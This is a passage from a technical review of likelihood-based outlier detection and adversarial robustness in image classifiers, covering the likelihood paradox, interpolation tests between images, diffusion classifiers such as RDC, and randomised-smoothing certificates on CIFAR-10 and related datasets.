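Kamkari and colleagues explain the puzzle with local geometry. Around any point, a model's density extends widely in some directions and narrowly in others. They call the number of wide directions the local intrinsic dimension, and expect it to be lower around simple images. A region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with few wide directions can have very high density but almost no probability.

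For example, suppose the region around house numbers has 100 fewer wide directions than the region around training images, and each wide direction is ten times as wide as a narrow one. If both regions had the same probability, the density around house numbers would be 10^100 times as high. The model could reduce the probability of that region by a factor of 10^90, so that it would never generate a house number, and the density there would still be ten billion times as high. Proposition 1 uses the same effect, since its unit ball has a high density but contains almost none of the data.

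Their detector rejects an image if either its likelihood or its estimated local dimension is too low. For models trained on CIFAR-10, this raises the AUC for SVHN from about 6 to 93.6 with a flow and 94.4 with a diffusion model. For CelebA, the AUC reaches only about 65 with either model. These tests used unaltered images from other datasets, so they do not show whether the dimension threshold would stop an attacker.

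Kamkari and colleagues dispute Zhang and colleagues' view that inaccurate models cause the problem. They found that likelihood often fails to separate foreign images even from images the model generated. A mismatch between the model and its training data cannot explain this failure, because the generated images follow the model's distribution exactly.

Work from 2026 has not settled the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists both typical sets and low-level features among the accepted explanations, while Lu and colleagues call the cause an open problem. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ranking by disturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of training images. The method still worked when the flow received only meaningless noise instead of the image. In that case, the information about the input must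 come from the comparison with stored images, and the flow only measures the strength of the disturbance.

### What happens between two images

Class labels might have helped, because an accurate generative classifier has to separate its classes. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by blending pairs of images from different classes:

x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x₁

As α goes from 0 to 1, one image fades into the other. Both originals had to pass the detector and receive the correct label. For each pair, Fetaya and colleagues checked 100 values of α and recorded the likelihood and the probabilities of the two classes.

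| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images | 1,487 | 1,179 |
| Pairs whose blends all pass the detector | 0.5% | 100% |
| Average likelihood between the originals | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Class probabilities | Both drop quickly | One class passes smoothly into the other |

On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend, although it rejects 21.4% of real test images. The comparison is slightly unfair because all the blends were made from images the detector had already accepted. Still, a useful detector should reject most blends halfway between the originals.

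Fetaya and colleagues suspect that maximum likelihood training itself causes this. A model that cannot fit every group of images exactly tends to spread its density over the gaps between them rather than leave any group out. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a single Gaussian fitted to data it cannot fit well. If half the data lie near −1 and half near +1, the best Gaussian is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no data.

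In high dimensions, the effect on blends can be large. Suppose we fit one Gaussian to images with d values each, and blend two independent samples from it. The blend is closer to the centre than either sample, and its log-likelihood is higher on average by

d α(1 − α) nats

For an equal blend with 3,072 values, the increase is 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension. This is about 20 times the standard deviation of the log-likelihood under such a Gaussian, so a detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would easily catch the blend.

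An upper threshold on likelihood probably would not work for the CIFAR-10 flows. Blended images have only slightly higher log-likelihoods than real images, and the log-likelihoods of real images vary by more than a thousand bits. A threshold low enough to reject most blends would also reject many ordinary photographs.

Image complexity may explain why the two datasets behave differently. An MNIST digit consists mostly of black and nearly white pixels. A blend of two digits contains both sets of strokes in intermediate greys, so it is more complex than either original. Blending two photographs also adds contours, but it lowers the contrast and averages out fine texture. If the second effect is stronger, the blend is simpler than the original photographs. I infer this explanation from the work on foreign datasets, since Fetaya and colleagues did not measure the complexity of their blends.

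### How blends help the boundary attack

An attacker who wants a photograph of a truck to be classified as "frog" can start the boundary attack from a real photograph of a frog, which passes the detector. The attack then moves this image towards the truck photograph until the label is about to change. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepts every blend of the two photographs along the way, so it doesn't stop this first stage.

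The blend at that point is still far from the truck. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart in L2 distance, while the attack budget is only 0.13. The attack therefore continues with small random steps along the decision boundary, keeping a step only if the image is still accepted as a "frog" and can move closer to the truck. The blend test checks only straight lines between real images, so the evidence that this second stage works comes from the attack's success on every CIFAR-10 image.

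On MNIST, nearly every straight path crosses a region that the detector rejects, which is where the adapted attack got stuck.

### MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds

CIFAR-10 photographs differ from MNIST digits in many ways and are also harder to classify. To separate these factors, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs converted to grey, leaving the pixels that identify the digit unchanged. They also made versions with the backgrounds blurred to remove fine detail, and trained a flow with the reweighted loss on each version.

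| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Unblurred backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The backgrounds hardly affect accuracy, but they make the images much harder to model. Images with unblurred backgrounds need even more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images. They still need fewer bits in total, about 4,700 per image compared with 10,800, because they have only one colour channel. Plain MNIST images need about 1,100 bits each.

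Blends of digits on unblurred backgrounds behaved like CIFAR-10 blends, with no fall in likelihood between the originals. The flow labels 98% of digits on these backgrounds correctly, so confusion between classes cannot be the main cause of this behavior. Variation unrelated to class is enough to remove the low-likelihood region between digits.

Fetaya and colleagues explain the result in terms of entropy, the amount of uncertainty in the data. They argue that the label accounts for much of the uncertainty in an MNIST image but little in a CIFAR-10 image. The claim about MNIST cannot be literally true, because the label carries at most 3.3 bits, about 0.3% of the bits their flow needs to encode even an MNIST digit. The label may still explain much of the pixel variance in MNIST, which is a different quantity from entropy, because the average image of a digit predicts most pixels well.

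The experiment does support a simpler version of the argument, that a large amount of variation unrelated to the class makes blends hard to reject. However, the photographs also introduced many intermediate greys. A half-faded stroke on a black background is unlike anything in the training data, but it does not stand out among the greys of a photograph. Strongly blurred backgrounds could help separate the two explanations, because they contain many greys but take only 1.67 bits per dimension to encode. The paper shows blend results only for unblurred backgrounds.

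The paper also reports no attacks on any version of this dataset. The results explain the difference in how the flows score blends, but the success of the boundary attack on digits with photographic backgrounds is still an untested prediction.

### A classifier that gives blends a low likelihood

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blend test with their score-based classifier on CIFAR-10. They measured the likelihood at 24 points between the two images in each of 500 pairs. The average now fell between the originals, as it had on MNIST. The experiment had no detection threshold, so it does not show what share of the blends a detector would reject.

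The score-based model did better than the flows on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, where the entropy and photographic backgrounds were the same. Variation unrelated to the class therefore makes the task harder but does not force a model to assign blends a high likelihood. A single Gaussian would have assigned the blends a much higher likelihood than the originals, so the score-based model must have learned something about photographs beyond their average and the correlations between pairs of pixels.

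This success does not make likelihood a reliable outlier detector in general. The diffusion model that Kamkari and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to nearly all images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The two models differ but belong to the same family, so a model of this kind may detect superimposed photographs but miss smooth images of an unfamiliar kind.

PGD still fooled the classifier every time, even though the model gave low likelihoods to images between classes. PGD starts from the original image, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. The middle of a typical blend path between two photographs is about 10 away from the original. A model can therefore give low likelihoods all along the middle of that path and still misclassify images very close to the original.

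A blend test is most informative about attacks that start from another image and have to evade a detector at every step. Zimmermann and colleagues did not run such an attack, so their classifier might block the boundary attack if it had a likelihood threshold. A gradient attack could still search close to the original image for a misclassified image that passes the threshold.

### Why robustness on MNIST did not carry over

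MNIST models are robust in two ways, which may have different causes. ABS, the classifier made of ten autoencoders, usually keeps the correct label under small L2 changes. Attacks do change the labels that the MNIST flows assign, but the flows' likelihood threshold detects many of these attacks. Each explanation for the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 fits one of these results better than the other.

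Variation unrelated to the class is the best explanation for the difference in detection between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The background experiment changed this variation while keeping the digits easy to classify, and the results for the blends changed as predicted. But this evidence covers only one kind of flow and one kind of outlier, and the score-based model avoids the problem with blends on the same photographs.

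Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that pixel distance suits digits better than photographs. This applies well to ABS, because the lower bound on its robustness depends directly on that distance. Two photographs of the same kind of animal can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel distance does not separate classes of photographs.

Pixel distance explains the results for flows less well than those for ABS. A flow does not compare an image with a reconstruction, yet its likelihood threshold works much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The background experiment cannot show whether pixel distance or entropy explains the ABS results, because new backgrounds also increase the pixel distance between two images of the same digit. Training ABS on those images and attacking it would show whether its labels remain robust, but not which explanation is correct.

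The third explanation is that robust labels need a short hidden code. Zimmermann and colleagues base this on the ABS experiments of Chen and colleagues. The score-based model keeps every dimension, so this may help explain why its labels are so fragile. It cannot explain the blend results, because the MNIST flows also keep every dimension and still reject blends on nearly all paths, and the score-based model itself gives blends of photographs a low likelihood.

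The effect of code length is also difficult to isolate. Eight numbers can encode the slant, thickness and shape of a digit, but encoding a photograph's background, lighting and object position takes many more. A classifier restricted to a short code would reconstruct most photographs badly under every class, including the correct one. In the bound for ABS, a poor reconstruction under the correct class reduces the size of the change that the classifier is guaranteed to withstand, so shortening the code could remove the robustness it was meant to provide.

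## Attack tests and certificates for diffusion classifiers

PGD fooled the score-based classifier on every CIFAR-10 image, but diffusion classifiers have been much more robust. They compare how well the same kind of network removes noise under each label. The most robust version kept about 76% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Related versions come with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label of a particular image. These systems are designed to label attacked images correctly, not to reject them, so the results are only indirect evidence about detection.

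### From denoising errors to class probabilities

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix each image x with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x + σ_t ε

The index t runs over the noise levels, often a thousand of them, and the image fades relative to the noise as t rises. A network n receives the noisy image, the noise level and a label y, and predicts the noise. Its errors give the ELBO for that class:

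log p(x|y) ≥ C − average of w_t ‖n(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

The average runs over noise levels and random draws of ε. The weight w_t sets how much each noise level counts, and C is small enough to ignore. The correct label helps the network separate the image from the noise, so the error should be lowest for the correct class.

The classifier uses this bound in place of the log-likelihood and applies Bayes' rule. With equal priors, and with L(y) as the average weighted error for class y,

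p(y|x) = exp(−L(y)) / Σ exp(−L(c))

where the sum runs over all classes c. If the error is 105 for "cat" and 107 for "dog", and there are no other classes, "cat" has a probability of 0.88. Chen and colleagues, who built the most robust version, prove this formula for the case where the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO vanishes for every class. In fact the gap only has to be the same for every class, because a common gap cancels in Bayes' rule.

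The choice of weights greatly affects accuracy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tried several sets of weights with one network on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 44.53% with the weights that make the formula a true ELBO, 85.76% with equal weights, and 94.92% with the weights used to train the network, so the most accurate score is not a bound on the log-likelihood.

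A diffusion model can also generate good images but classify badly. The basic classifier runs its network once per class at every noise level, so Chen and colleagues built a faster "multi-head" network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. After ordinary diffusion training, it matched the standard network's loss and image quality almost exactly but labelled only 60% of images correctly, because its predictions hardly differed between classes. They fixed this by training it to copy the standard network's prediction for each class.

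### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen and colleagues found that a trained network's denoising errors on attacked images were much larger than those of an ideal network. They put this down to an inaccurate density or a loose ELBO in the regions where attacked images lie. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) therefore moves the image to a region of higher likelihood before classifying it. Since the correct label is unknown, this step runs the network without one:

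minimise the average of w_t ‖n(z_t, t) − ε‖², subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ 8/255 in L-infinity

Here z is the moved image. RDC takes five gradient steps, each with one random noise level and one random draw of noise, and then classifies z. The limit of 8/255 keeps the image from drifting into another class. In tests of RDC, robust accuracy rose and then fell as this limit increased. PixelDefend repaired images on the same principle, and stronger attacks later defeated it.

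They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. For comparison, they included networks with adversarial training in one norm or the other:

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
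| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

RDC beats the L-infinity network on L-infinity attacks and comes close to the L2 network on L2 attacks. Each of those networks does much worse on the norm it was not trained for, while RDC does well on both without training on attacks. With 512 images, though, RDC's 75.67% has a sampling error of nearly four points either way, and its lead over the L-infinity network is under five points. RDC also takes 1.43 seconds per image, compared with 0.01 for the adversarially trained networks.

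Results on other datasets come from even fewer images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy at 8/255, ten percentage points more than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. On 256 ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, it led 58.40% to 56.64% at 4/255, a difference of four or five images.

Another attack, StAdv, shifts pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their values. It reduced the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks to about 5% or less, but the plain diffusion classifier stayed at 93.55%, its accuracy on clean images. An attack that causes no additional errors may be unsuited to the model, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

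### Which part of the system provides the robustness

Chen and colleagues also tried a likelihood step that averages over all noise levels each time, in place of one level picked at random. They put either an ordinary classifier or the standard diffusion classifier after it. These are the robust accuracies in L-infinity:

| Likelihood step | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
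| None | – | 35.94% |
| All noise levels | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| One random noise level | 71.68% | 80.07% |

(The main result of 75.67% is for the faster multi-head network with random noise levels.)

With random noise levels, the likelihood step protects even an ordinary classifier, and the diffusion classifier adds only eight points. The ordinary classifier fails almost completely when all noise levels are used, so nearly all the robustness in that case depends on the diffusion classifier.

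The researchers attribute the benefit of randomness to smoothing, which averages out small regions where the classifier is wrong. But randomness could also have produced the 69-point gap merely by making the attack less effective. They reject this explanation because they averaged over many draws to account for the randomness. This doubt matters less for RDC, which gains only seven points from random noise levels.

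Another experiment shows that the training objective matters. When the researchers trained the multi-head network with an ordinary classification loss, it labelled 82.48% of clean test images correctly but had zero robust accuracy. The same attacks can therefore break a network of this design, despite its randomness. They suggest that a network has to learn robust features to remove noise, and that a classification loss does not require these features.

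### How thorough the attacks were

The likelihood step follows gradients of the network, so an attacker needs second derivatives to compute the gradient of the whole system. Chen and colleagues mostly used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the likelihood step as normal but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. AutoAttack then uses this gradient to search for a perturbation.

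| Gradient | Steps in RDC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 5 | 75.67% |
| Approximate | 1 | 69.92% |
| Exact | 1 | 69.53% |

Exact gradients needed so much memory that the researchers could compute them only for a version of RDC with a single likelihood step. On that version, attacks using the exact gradient fooled the classifier on just two more images than attacks using the approximation. The researchers conclude that the approximation is good enough, but nobody has checked this for the five steps that RDC normally takes.

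The one-step comparison may also be less informative than it looks. As printed, the update rule divides the gradient by the sum of its 3,072 absolute values and multiplies by 0.1. One step would then change a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, too little to plausibly explain the rise in robust accuracy from 36% to 70%. If the intended divisor is the mean, one step pushes most values to the limit of 8/255. For those values, the moved image is the input plus or minus a constant, and the exact gradient equals the approximate one. The two attacks would then be almost certain to agree, even if a better attack exists.

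One of two further attacks looked for misclassified images with a low denoising error, which the likelihood step should change little. It used three weights for the denoising error and counted as successful if any of them worked. RDC kept 77.54% accuracy, so this attack was weaker than the default.

The other attack tried to give an image the same class scores as a clean image from another class. It left 90.04% accuracy, slightly more than RDC's accuracy on clean images, so the attack failed completely and provides no evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had broken deep Bayes on CIFAR-10 with a similar idea, but they matched a network's internal features rather than its final scores.

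Randomness does not seem to have hidden the gradient from the default attack. On 64 images, RDC kept 68.75% accuracy whether the attack used one gradient at each step or averaged five or ten. For the diffusion classifier, gradients from different random draws pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

### Later tests and current rivals

Stronger attacks have greatly lowered the measured robustness of DiffPure, a related defence that adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% by computing the exact gradient. In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging 20 exact gradients at each step, and measured 45.83%. Their attack took 400,000 runs of the diffusion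 network per image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the original gains as overestimated, and names randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as the main obstacles to testing such defences.

RDC has the same two obstacles, and the results above all come from its designers. The *ADBM* paper, which shares an author with RDC's, compares the two methods on flexibility and computation, and reports that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation to run. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (Mei, Dong and Xu, 2024) lists RDC at 73.24%, the designers' own figure for the version with all noise levels. Neither comparison is an independent test of RDC's robustness.

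*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a plain diffusion classifier. Its accuracy fell from 89.44% on clean images to 50.17% under FGSM and 42.30% under 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation size of 0.05. The other models' accuracy fell to zero under PGD. But 40 steps of PGD lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy only about eight points more than the single step of FGSM, which suggests that the extra steps were not working well. Additional training to raise the likelihood under the correct class increased accuracy under PGD to 70.02%.

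PGD can also overstate a classifier's robustness even with many steps. The classifier of Mei and colleagues uses a diffusion process to turn each photograph into one of ten fixed patterns, one for each class, rather than comparing likelihoods. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, it kept 84.7% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with averaged gradients, but only 59.9% under AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack.

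The adversarially trained network that RDC beat in L-infinity dates from 2023, so the result does not show that RDC would beat the best such networks today. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. Its method uses a diffusion model to supply extra training images and to guide what the classifier learns. Both additions improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The classifier does not use the diffusion model at test time, so it runs at its normal speed.

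### An ideal model that contains the test images

Chen and colleagues also worked out how a diffusion classifier would behave with a perfect network. They took a finite set of labelled images and derived the network with the lowest possible denoising error on that set. In the resulting classifier, the score of class y is

−average of (α_t / σ_t²) ‖Σ s_i (x − x_i)‖²

The sum runs over the stored images x_i of class y, and s_i is the probability that the noisy version of x came from x_i. These probabilities add up to 1.

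If each class had only one stored image, s_i would be 1 and the score would be a negative constant times the squared distance from x to that image, so the classifier would choose the class whose image is nearest to x. With many images per class and little noise, nearly all the probability falls on the nearest image of the class. The formula gives the largest weights to low noise levels, so the ideal classifier behaves much like a nearest-neighbour rule.

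The classifier using the ideal network kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack in both norms. The researchers see this as support for the idea that accurate density estimation makes classification robust. But they define the ideal network as the best one for the training and test images together, so the stored set includes the original of every attacked image and its correct label.

An L-infinity change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in L2. A nearest-neighbour rule that has stored the original can misclassify the changed image only if an image from another class lies within twice that distance of the original, about 3.5. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart, so the perfect result was almost certain in advance. For a new photograph, the rule would have to rely on the nearest training image, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

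The result is consistent with Proposition 1, under which a near-perfect model can miss attacks on some data but does not have to. The ideal network is also not near-perfect in the sense of that proof, because its distribution contains only the stored images, which makes its KL(p‖q) from the true distribution of photographs infinite. It withstands the attacks because it makes no mistakes near the test images, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee this.

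### How noise limits an attack

However many attacks fail, a better one might succeed, so the same group looked for a guarantee. Chen and colleagues base it on a general property of Gaussian noise. Take any function f with values between 0 and 1, and average f(x + σε) over random draws of ε. When an attacker moves x slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps most of its old position. The average therefore cannot change quickly. Its slope is at most

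1 / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ

no matter how irregular f is.

A diffusion classifier's score is also an average over noise, so it has a maximum slope too. The proof assumes that the network's denoised images have values between 0 and 1, which clipping can ensure. When the input moves, the denoising error changes for two reasons: the noisy copies shift, and so does the clean image that the network is trying to recover. The researchers limit each effect separately and add the limits. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, p_B that of the runner-up, and D the number of pixel values. No L2 perturbation shorter than R can change the label, where

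R = √2 (p_A − p_B) / [(√(2/π) + 2/√D) × average of w_t/σ_t]

The dimension D has little effect, because 2/√D is only 0.04 for a CIFAR-10 image.

This certificate is valid but very weak. Even if the classifier were completely certain, R would be only 0.39, and its average on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. Ignoring the lowest noise levels raised the average to 0.156. The researchers warn that this change could reduce the classifier's actual robustness, because it would rely on noisier images.

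The bound is loose partly because it assumes the steepest possible slope along the attacker's entire path. Measured slopes on CIFAR-10 were below 0.02. But a gentle slope protects a label only if the top two classes have clearly different probabilities. If those probabilities differ by nearly 1, a slope of 0.02 would rule out any change of label within an L2 distance of 25, which is more than the typical distance between two photographs. Attacks at 8/255 changed most labels within a distance of 1.74. If the slope stays below 0.02, the top two probabilities for those images must have differed by less than about 0.07.

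### Certified accuracy by radius

Randomised smoothing gives a stronger certificate. It adds noise of one fixed strength σ to the image thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A now be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

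where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.58. The bounds come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The classifier has to label the noisy copies correctly, but a plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean images. Chen and colleagues developed two variants that use only noise levels above that of the input. The exact-posterior variant uses an ELBO for the noisy image itself. At each level, it compares two predictions of a slightly less noisy image, one calculated from the actual input and the other from the network's output for the class.

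The approximate-posterior variant first denoises the input without a label, then measures how well the network recovers this denoised image when given each class. The researchers show that this amounts to averaging the first variant's score over many noisy versions of the denoised image, although it needs only one extra run of the network.

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of 512 CIFAR-10 images that are classified correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size. DensePure, an earlier method, denoises the copies and passes them to an ordinary classifier.

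| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, then plain diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Exact posterior, 100 noise levels | 77.4% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| Approximate posterior, 100 noise levels | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Approximate posterior, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

At a radius of 0.5, the best variant certifies 70.7% of images, about six points more than DensePure. Its advantage almost disappears at a radius of 1.0. Certifying that radius requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images from 91.2% to 77.3%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64, the approximate-posterior variant certifies 46.3% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 37.5% for the next best method.

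These certificates apply to the smoothed variants and cover smaller changes than the L-infinity attacks on RDC, so they do not establish how robust RDC is. An L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees protection against every L-infinity change only up to 4.6/255, and a radius of 0.5 only up to 2.3/255. Covering every change up to 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

The certificates also do not depend on accurate likelihoods. The bound for ABS required the wrong autoencoders to reproduce the image poorly, but randomised smoothing works with any classifier. A better diffusion model increases the certified radius only by labelling more of the noisy copies correctly. Averaging over noise may also explain why the plain diffusion classifier is more robust than the score-based one. The score-based classifier calculates its likelihood along a single path for each class, without this averaging, so the slope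 is not limited in the same way.

Certification is too slow for ordinary use. With 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 100 million network evaluations. The paper gives a figure ten times as high, which does not match its own formula. One ImageNet image takes about 100,000 seconds (more than a day) on a single graphics processor, even after a quick first pass has ruled out unlikely classes. The researchers describe the benefits as primarily theoretical. For practical use, they recommend the plain diffusion classifier, which they expect to be more robust than the variants with stronger certificates.

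### Diffusion features and autoregressive classifiers

A classifier can also use a diffusion network's internal features without calculating likelihoods, which takes less compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on such features without adversarial training and reports good robustness. It also examines how the result depends on the noise level and on which network block supplies the features.

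*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* assesses a 2025 method of this kind less favourably. The method leaves the diffusion network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top. It depends heavily on random noise at test time, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over that noise. It was also less robust than adversarial training. The diffusion network's features still seem to contain some robust information, since they improve adversarial training when the classifier being trained learns to match them.

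The accuracies given earlier for autoregressive classifiers from 2025 and 2026 were measured on unattacked images, so they are weak evidence of robustness. In one of these models, a barely visible disturbance changed most of an image's tokens, so an attacker might be able to alter the model's input drastically with a small change to the pixels. But converting images to tokens also makes gradients harder to compute, so a weak gradient attack could make such a classifier look more robust than it is.

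### Rejecting attacked images

RDC uses likelihood to repair images, never to reject them. Chen and colleagues state that it has no detector, but they tested whether the ELBO and the likelihood could separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones. Both scores detected some corruptions, such as blur and Gaussian noise, but had difficulty with fog and frost. All these corruptions are average-case outliers, so the test does not show whether either score would detect an attack.

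Their attack with a penalty on denoising error comes closer to a test of detection. It searches for images with a wrong label and a low error, which is what an attacker would need to get past a likelihood threshold. But they report only how often RDC labelled the attacked images correctly, not the images' likelihoods. A proper test would set a threshold on clean images and count the mislabelled attacked images that pass it. It should also include a boundary attack, because that attack defeated the CIFAR-10 flows.

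In principle, a robust classifier can be turned into a detector that needs no likelihood threshold. By Tramèr's converse theorem, a classifier robust at 8/255 gives a detector robust at 16/255 on the same images. If RDC's results are correct and its random choices are fixed in advance, a detector built from it would withstand attacks at 16/255 on about 76% of images. It would also reject the 14% of clean images that RDC labels correctly but not robustly. But nobody knows an efficient way to run such a detector.
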